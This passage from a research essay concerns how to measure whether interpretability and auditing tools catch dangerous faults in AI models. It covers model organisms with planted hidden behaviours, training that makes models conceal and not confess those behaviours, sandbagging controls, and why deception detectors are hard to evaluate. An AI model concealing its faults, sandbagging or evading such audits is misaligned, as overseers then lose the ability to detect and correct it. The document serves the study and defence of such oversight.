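With more than two kinds of model, even the sign of the gap can depend on the scale used to score need. A tool might catch 70% of trivial problems, 95% of moderate ones and 75% of grave ones, with each kind equally common. The gap is then positive if their needs are scored 1, 9 and 10, but negative if they are scored 1, 2 and 100. A study should therefore report the gap under several scales.

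The formula doesn't count false alarms, so a tool that flags every model would get a perfect score. To prevent this, researchers can set each tool's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on sound models, then compare how many problems each one catches. An overseer who already has other tools can use uplift in place of r in the formula.

### Choosing the models

A random sample would be inefficient even if researchers could obtain one. In the example, 1,000 random models would include about ten dangerous ones, which account for half of the total need. If each model counts once, as caught or missed, the standard error of the need-weighted figure is about 8 percentage points. Testing 100 dangerous models and 100 others, then weighting the results, reduces the error to less than 3 points with a fifth as many models.

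The test models should range from sound ones, to ones with harmless quirks, to ones with serious faults. Many should be sound, because a method that often raises false alarms can pass a small test by chance. The saboteur audit by Treutlein and colleagues included only two sound models, and a method that wrongly flags half of all sound models would clear both a quarter of the time.

Researchers could train models in pairs to test whether harm itself makes a difference. Wang, Bau and Wallace used pairs for a related purpose. For each of 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car, they trained a second model on the same rule with a different method. Both models in a pair follow the same rule, so the rule's difficulty can't explain why a tool does better on one of them. The logit lens improved most in the pairs where the new model had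 kept more general knowledge and conversational ability, and changes in the models' measured qualities explained an extra 25% of the variation in its improvement.

A study of need could compare pairs of models whose faults differ only in how much harm they could cause. For example, one model might overstate the safe dose of a vitamin and the other the safe dose of a heart drug, with the same trigger and equally often. But if dangerous faults in real models are usually rarer or better hidden than harmless ones, matching the pairs would remove part of the difference in reliability that concerns overseers. The study would therefore also need models whose faults vary in rarity and concealment, and an estimate of how often harmful faults are rare or hidden in practice.

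AuditBench, unlike Szablewski and colleagues, made no adjustments to keep quirks equally strong. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that AuditBench models with the stronger training against confession showed their planted behaviours on everyday requests much more often than models with the weaker training. Activation oracles nevertheless helped investigators much less with these models. Part of this drop may have nothing to do with the activations, since behaviours that appear more often are easier to find through conversation, which leaves less for a tool to add. But a natural-language autoencoder's output also mentioned the behaviours less often for these models, and that result doesn't depend on what conversation reveals. The paper's explanation is that the stronger training reduces a model's access to knowledge of its own behaviour.

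Matching models on the strength of a planted behaviour isn't enough if they differ in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace reviewed 11 earlier studies that used model organisms. All had reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully reported whether the models could still hold an ordinary conversation. Before correcting AuditBench's training data, Sheshadri and colleagues found 2,240 transcripts in which a model wrote the user's next message. This unintended behaviour came almost entirely from models with the stronger training (2,235 transcripts), so it was confounded with the difference they wanted to study.

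Every behaviour should also appear in models trained in several ways. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that did much better than earlier ones on AuditBench's document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on the transcript-trained models. If a study used documents to train mild behaviours and transcripts to train serious ones, this method would appear to fail because the behaviours were serious, when the type of training could explain the result.

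### Comparing tools and rating need

If white-box tools perform worse on some models, that doesn't show a weakness of interpretability if black-box tools get worse by the same amount. Both kinds of tool should therefore be tested with the same investigator, budget and number of guesses. Wang, Bau and Wallace came close to this when they audited 163 models with biases in medical reasoning. Their investigator had 15 turns per model, and requesting a white-box result used two, so a tool was worth using only if it was more useful than the conversation it replaced.

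The investigator was best at identifying racial bias and worst at identifying age bias. All three white-box tools helped with racial bias, while honesty steering lowered the average score for age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. This is consistent with the tools helping least on hard cases, but the comparison covers only three biases.

One way to measure need is by how little a model's text reveals. In the same audit, black-box success was closely correlated with how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (rank correlation 0.79). The white-box tool matters more when the text reveals little, so researchers could check whether its uplift rises or falls as the text becomes less revealing.

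Rating harm takes human judgement, and the raters should finish before anyone runs a tool. Otherwise they may rate whatever the tool missed as more harmful because it was missed. They should also know where each model would be used. If raters disagree, the study can calculate the gap once for each rater.

Researchers should also work out beforehand how many models they need. If each model counts once, a study needs about 90 models of each kind to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result when reliability falls from 70% to 50%. The study should test directly whether the tool's benefit differs between ordinary and dangerous models. A benefit could be statistically significant on ordinary models but not on dangerous ones just because the study includes fewer dangerous models.

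### Applying this to AuditBench

AuditBench has the same 14 behaviours in each of its four kinds of model. If need depends only on how harmful the behaviour is, average need is the same across the four kinds, so the fall in uplift between them adds nothing to the covariance.

Need might instead depend on what other methods miss. Suppose it is proportional to the share of runs in which the agent fails using conversation alone. That share was 59.8% and 66.5% for the two kinds with weaker training, and the published averages imply about 66% for the two with stronger training. Because these shares are similar, weighting by them changes the average uplift by only about −0.2 percentage points. The result would be different for an overseer who relied on asking models to confess, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that models confessed in only about 1% to 2% of responses after the stronger training.

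The trend across the four kinds is also weak statistical evidence. White-box uplift was +6.7, +0.9, −3.5 and −3.8 percentage points, which falls at every step if the kinds go from least to most secretive. Four items can appear in 24 orders, so a perfect ranking has a one-in-24 chance of arising at random, assuming someone fixed the expected order in advance. The last two values are so close that it is fairer to treat them as tied, which raises the chance to one in 12.

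The first and last kinds differ by 10.5 points. Each kind had 224 runs with conversation alone and 1,120 with a white-box tool, so the standard error of the difference is roughly 5 points if the runs were independent. The difference is probably not just noise between runs, but a new set of behaviours could give a different result.

Low success rates can also make a tool's benefit look smaller in percentage points. On the easiest models, white-box tools raised success by 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9%, which multiplies the odds of success by 1.31. The same improvement in odds would add only 2.7 points to a success rate of 10%. On AuditBench's hardest models, where success averaged 22.2% across tools, it would add about 5 points. This effect therefore explains less than two points of the fall in uplift, and it can't explain why uplift became negative.

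The published results for individual models would support a better test. Each of the 14 behaviours was planted in two ways, each with weaker and with stronger training, which makes 28 pairs. If uplift were lower with stronger training in at least 20 pairs, the probability of getting that many by chance would be under 2%, assuming the pairs are independent. This would test the effect of concealment. To test the effect of harm, raters could score how harmful each behaviour is and compare the scores with uplift, though the correlation would have to be about −0.53 or stronger to be significant. Harm is also hard to separate from frequency in this set, because flattery appears in nearly every conversation and a secret loyalty to Russia only in some.

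### Null models

A tool's score means little without knowing what the same procedure would produce when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a formal test. Researchers run the whole analysis on B null models, which lack the mechanism in question, and calculate

p = (1 + the number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

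Suppose a probe is 84% accurate on a trained network, and probes on two of 20 randomised copies do at least as well. Then p is (2 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.14, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen significance level, however few copies there are. It also means the smallest possible p is 1/21 with 20 copies and 1/101 with 100.

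Besides using random weights, researchers can build a null model by re-initialising one block of layers, rotating the activations at random, using a partly trained checkpoint or shuffling the labels. Each rules out a different explanation, and some require almost no extra computation.

A natural way to test the relation between reliability and need is to shuffle the need ratings among the models and recalculate the covariance each time. Four kinds of model allow only 24 arrangements, so AuditBench's ranking can't give a p-value below 1 in 24. With 14 behaviours there are about 87 billion arrangements, and a random sample of 999 would allow a p-value as low as 0.001.

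Researchers would also need to check for lucky guesses. AuditBench's agent makes up to ten guesses about each model, and flattery is an obvious guess. Researchers could estimate the effect of luck by grading the guesses about one model against the behaviour planted in another. Unless they correct for luck, familiar behaviours will seem easier to detect than strange ones. If the strange ones are also more harmful, the study will show a negative gap even if the tools work equally well on both.

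Some questions about a network also have several right answers, which makes reliability hard to define. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a system that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either component alone doesn't change the output. One tool could report that A alone produces the behaviour and another that B alone does, and both would pass a test that removes everything else. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out B alone as the explanation. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, so both interventions are needed to show that both components matter. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish between the possible explanations. It is therefore better to test a tool on what behaviour the researchers planted than on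 which components cause it.

### Positive controls

Null models show when a tool finds something that isn't there, while positive controls test whether it can detect a signal that researchers know is present. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a tool that failed a positive control at exactly the point of interest.

The experiment measured how much of a given direction in the activations lies within a space defined by three directions for moral content, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Reblitz-Richardson measured this in the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the marker token just before the reply, where the refusal decision is read. Moral directions that were not used to define the space should have scored high, but they scored only 0.40 to 0.47. The 95th percentile was 0.557 for random directions drawn to match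 the overall variation in the activations.

The moral directions did no better than random ones because the activations at that token vary in so few ways. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is the variance along one of the main directions. Two equal variances of 5 give 100/50, or 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all of the variation is along one direction. At the marker token, PR was 14.7. A random direction in a space of 14.7 dimensions has a typical score of about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, on any three of them. In 1,000 dimensions it would be √(3/1,000), or about 0.05, and a real signal would stand out.

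Someone who skipped the control and found a low score for the refusal direction might have concluded that morality plays no part in the model's refusals. The test worked on the words of the request but not at the point of decision, a small example of a tool failing where it is needed. The other three models tested also had narrow activations at this point. But the cause is geometric and unrelated to danger, and comparing the refusal direction directly with the direction for moral judgement still worked there. The evidence comes from a single research programme.

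A comparison with random directions can itself fail. In Qwen2.5-7B, one entry of the activations accounted for 59% of the variance. Nearly all the random directions lined up with that entry, and their 95th percentile rose to 0.92, which left real signals almost no room to do better. Rescaling every entry to equal variance mostly fixed this.

Tests can also mislead when a model's starting point leaves little room for change. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning in favour of refusing, and the model then refused all seven harmless requests in the test. Inserting reasoning in favour of complying didn't change its answer to any of seven harmful requests. The model had begun by firmly refusing those requests, and a stronger version of the reasoning reversed 6 out of 10 refusals. The weaker version alone would have wrongly suggested that reasoning could only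 push the model towards refusal. A study of need could misjudge uplift in the same way. If conversation alone already catches 87% of one group's problems, no tool can add more than 13 percentage points there.

Each model in such a study should therefore have its own positive control, like the Institute's check on Oak, where the blue team told the model to sandbag and found that the team's probe didn't respond. The study should record failed controls separately from missed problems, because an overseer who knows that a tool isn't working can use another one, but an undetected miss gives false reassurance.

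### When nobody knows the right answer

All of this assumes that researchers know which models have a problem. For the worst models they may not, and the missing cases can distort the results. Suppose a tool catches half of all flaws, whether they are serious or minor. Ordinary tests reveal most of the minor flaws it misses, but few of the serious ones:

| | Serious flaws | Minor flaws |
|---|---|---|
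| Flaws that exist | 100 | 100 |
| Caught by the tool | 50 | 50 |
| Missed by the tool but found another way | 10 | 40 |
| Apparent reliability | 50/60 = 83% | 50/90 = 56% |

The tool is equally good on serious flaws and other flaws, but it seems much better on serious ones because the record omits the 40 that nobody found.

Wrong labels can have the opposite effect. If a tool is right 95% of the time and 2% of the labels are wrong at random, it will seem right 93% of the time. If 30% are wrong, it will seem right only 68% of the time. Serious cases are often the hardest to label, so reliability may appear to fall as need rises when only label quality has fallen.

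Good labels are especially scarce for deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe, whereas a stick insect misleads birds without intending to. A sleeper agent that responds to a trigger may be closer to the insect, so catching it may be little evidence that a method can catch a model that plans.

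Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying. In one test from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and its steady voice, as if writing fiction. When asked who would probably write prompts like those in MASK, Gemini often suggested an AI safety researcher. Some poor results for lie detectors on MASK may therefore reflect uncertainty about what counts as a lie.

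Researchers can make labelling easier by looking for statements that a model knows are false, whatever its motive. Any deception that involves such a statement would still count. But researchers would have to establish what the model believes, and a prompt can change that. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the identity. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief, in which case Gemini wasn't lying.

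A chain of thought that states an intention to deceive gives a much clearer label. But a study that relied on such labels would count as honest any deception that the chain of thought doesn't reveal. A person could have caught its positive cases by reading the text, so they are the cases where white-box tools are needed least.

Model organisms provide a known behaviour, though not a known motive, and CHIVE's experiments provide known causes for behaviours nobody planted, as long as those behaviours are common enough to measure. Researchers could also test tools on simple cases and hope that the results hold for harder ones. Smith and colleagues note that this has often worked in machine learning, but nobody can confirm that it works for strategic deception without some real examples. Researchers can partly check this approach on a graded set of models by predicting a tool's reliability on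 the hardest grade from its results on the easier ones, then testing the prediction. If the prediction fails, there is little reason to trust a similar one about models outside the set.

Real incidents could eventually provide better answers. When a serious flaw comes to light without the tool's help, investigators who don't know what it is could run the tool on a saved copy of the model. In the table's example, suppose incidents reveal 20 of the serious flaws, or one in five, regardless of whether the tool would catch them. The tool catches 10 of those 20, which gives the correct figure of 50%. The method also works for the minor flaws, since the tool catches 40 of the 80 that ordinary tests reveal. But it would overestimate reliability if the flaws the tool misses also tend to go undetected by other means, as they might if a model were deliberately hiding them.
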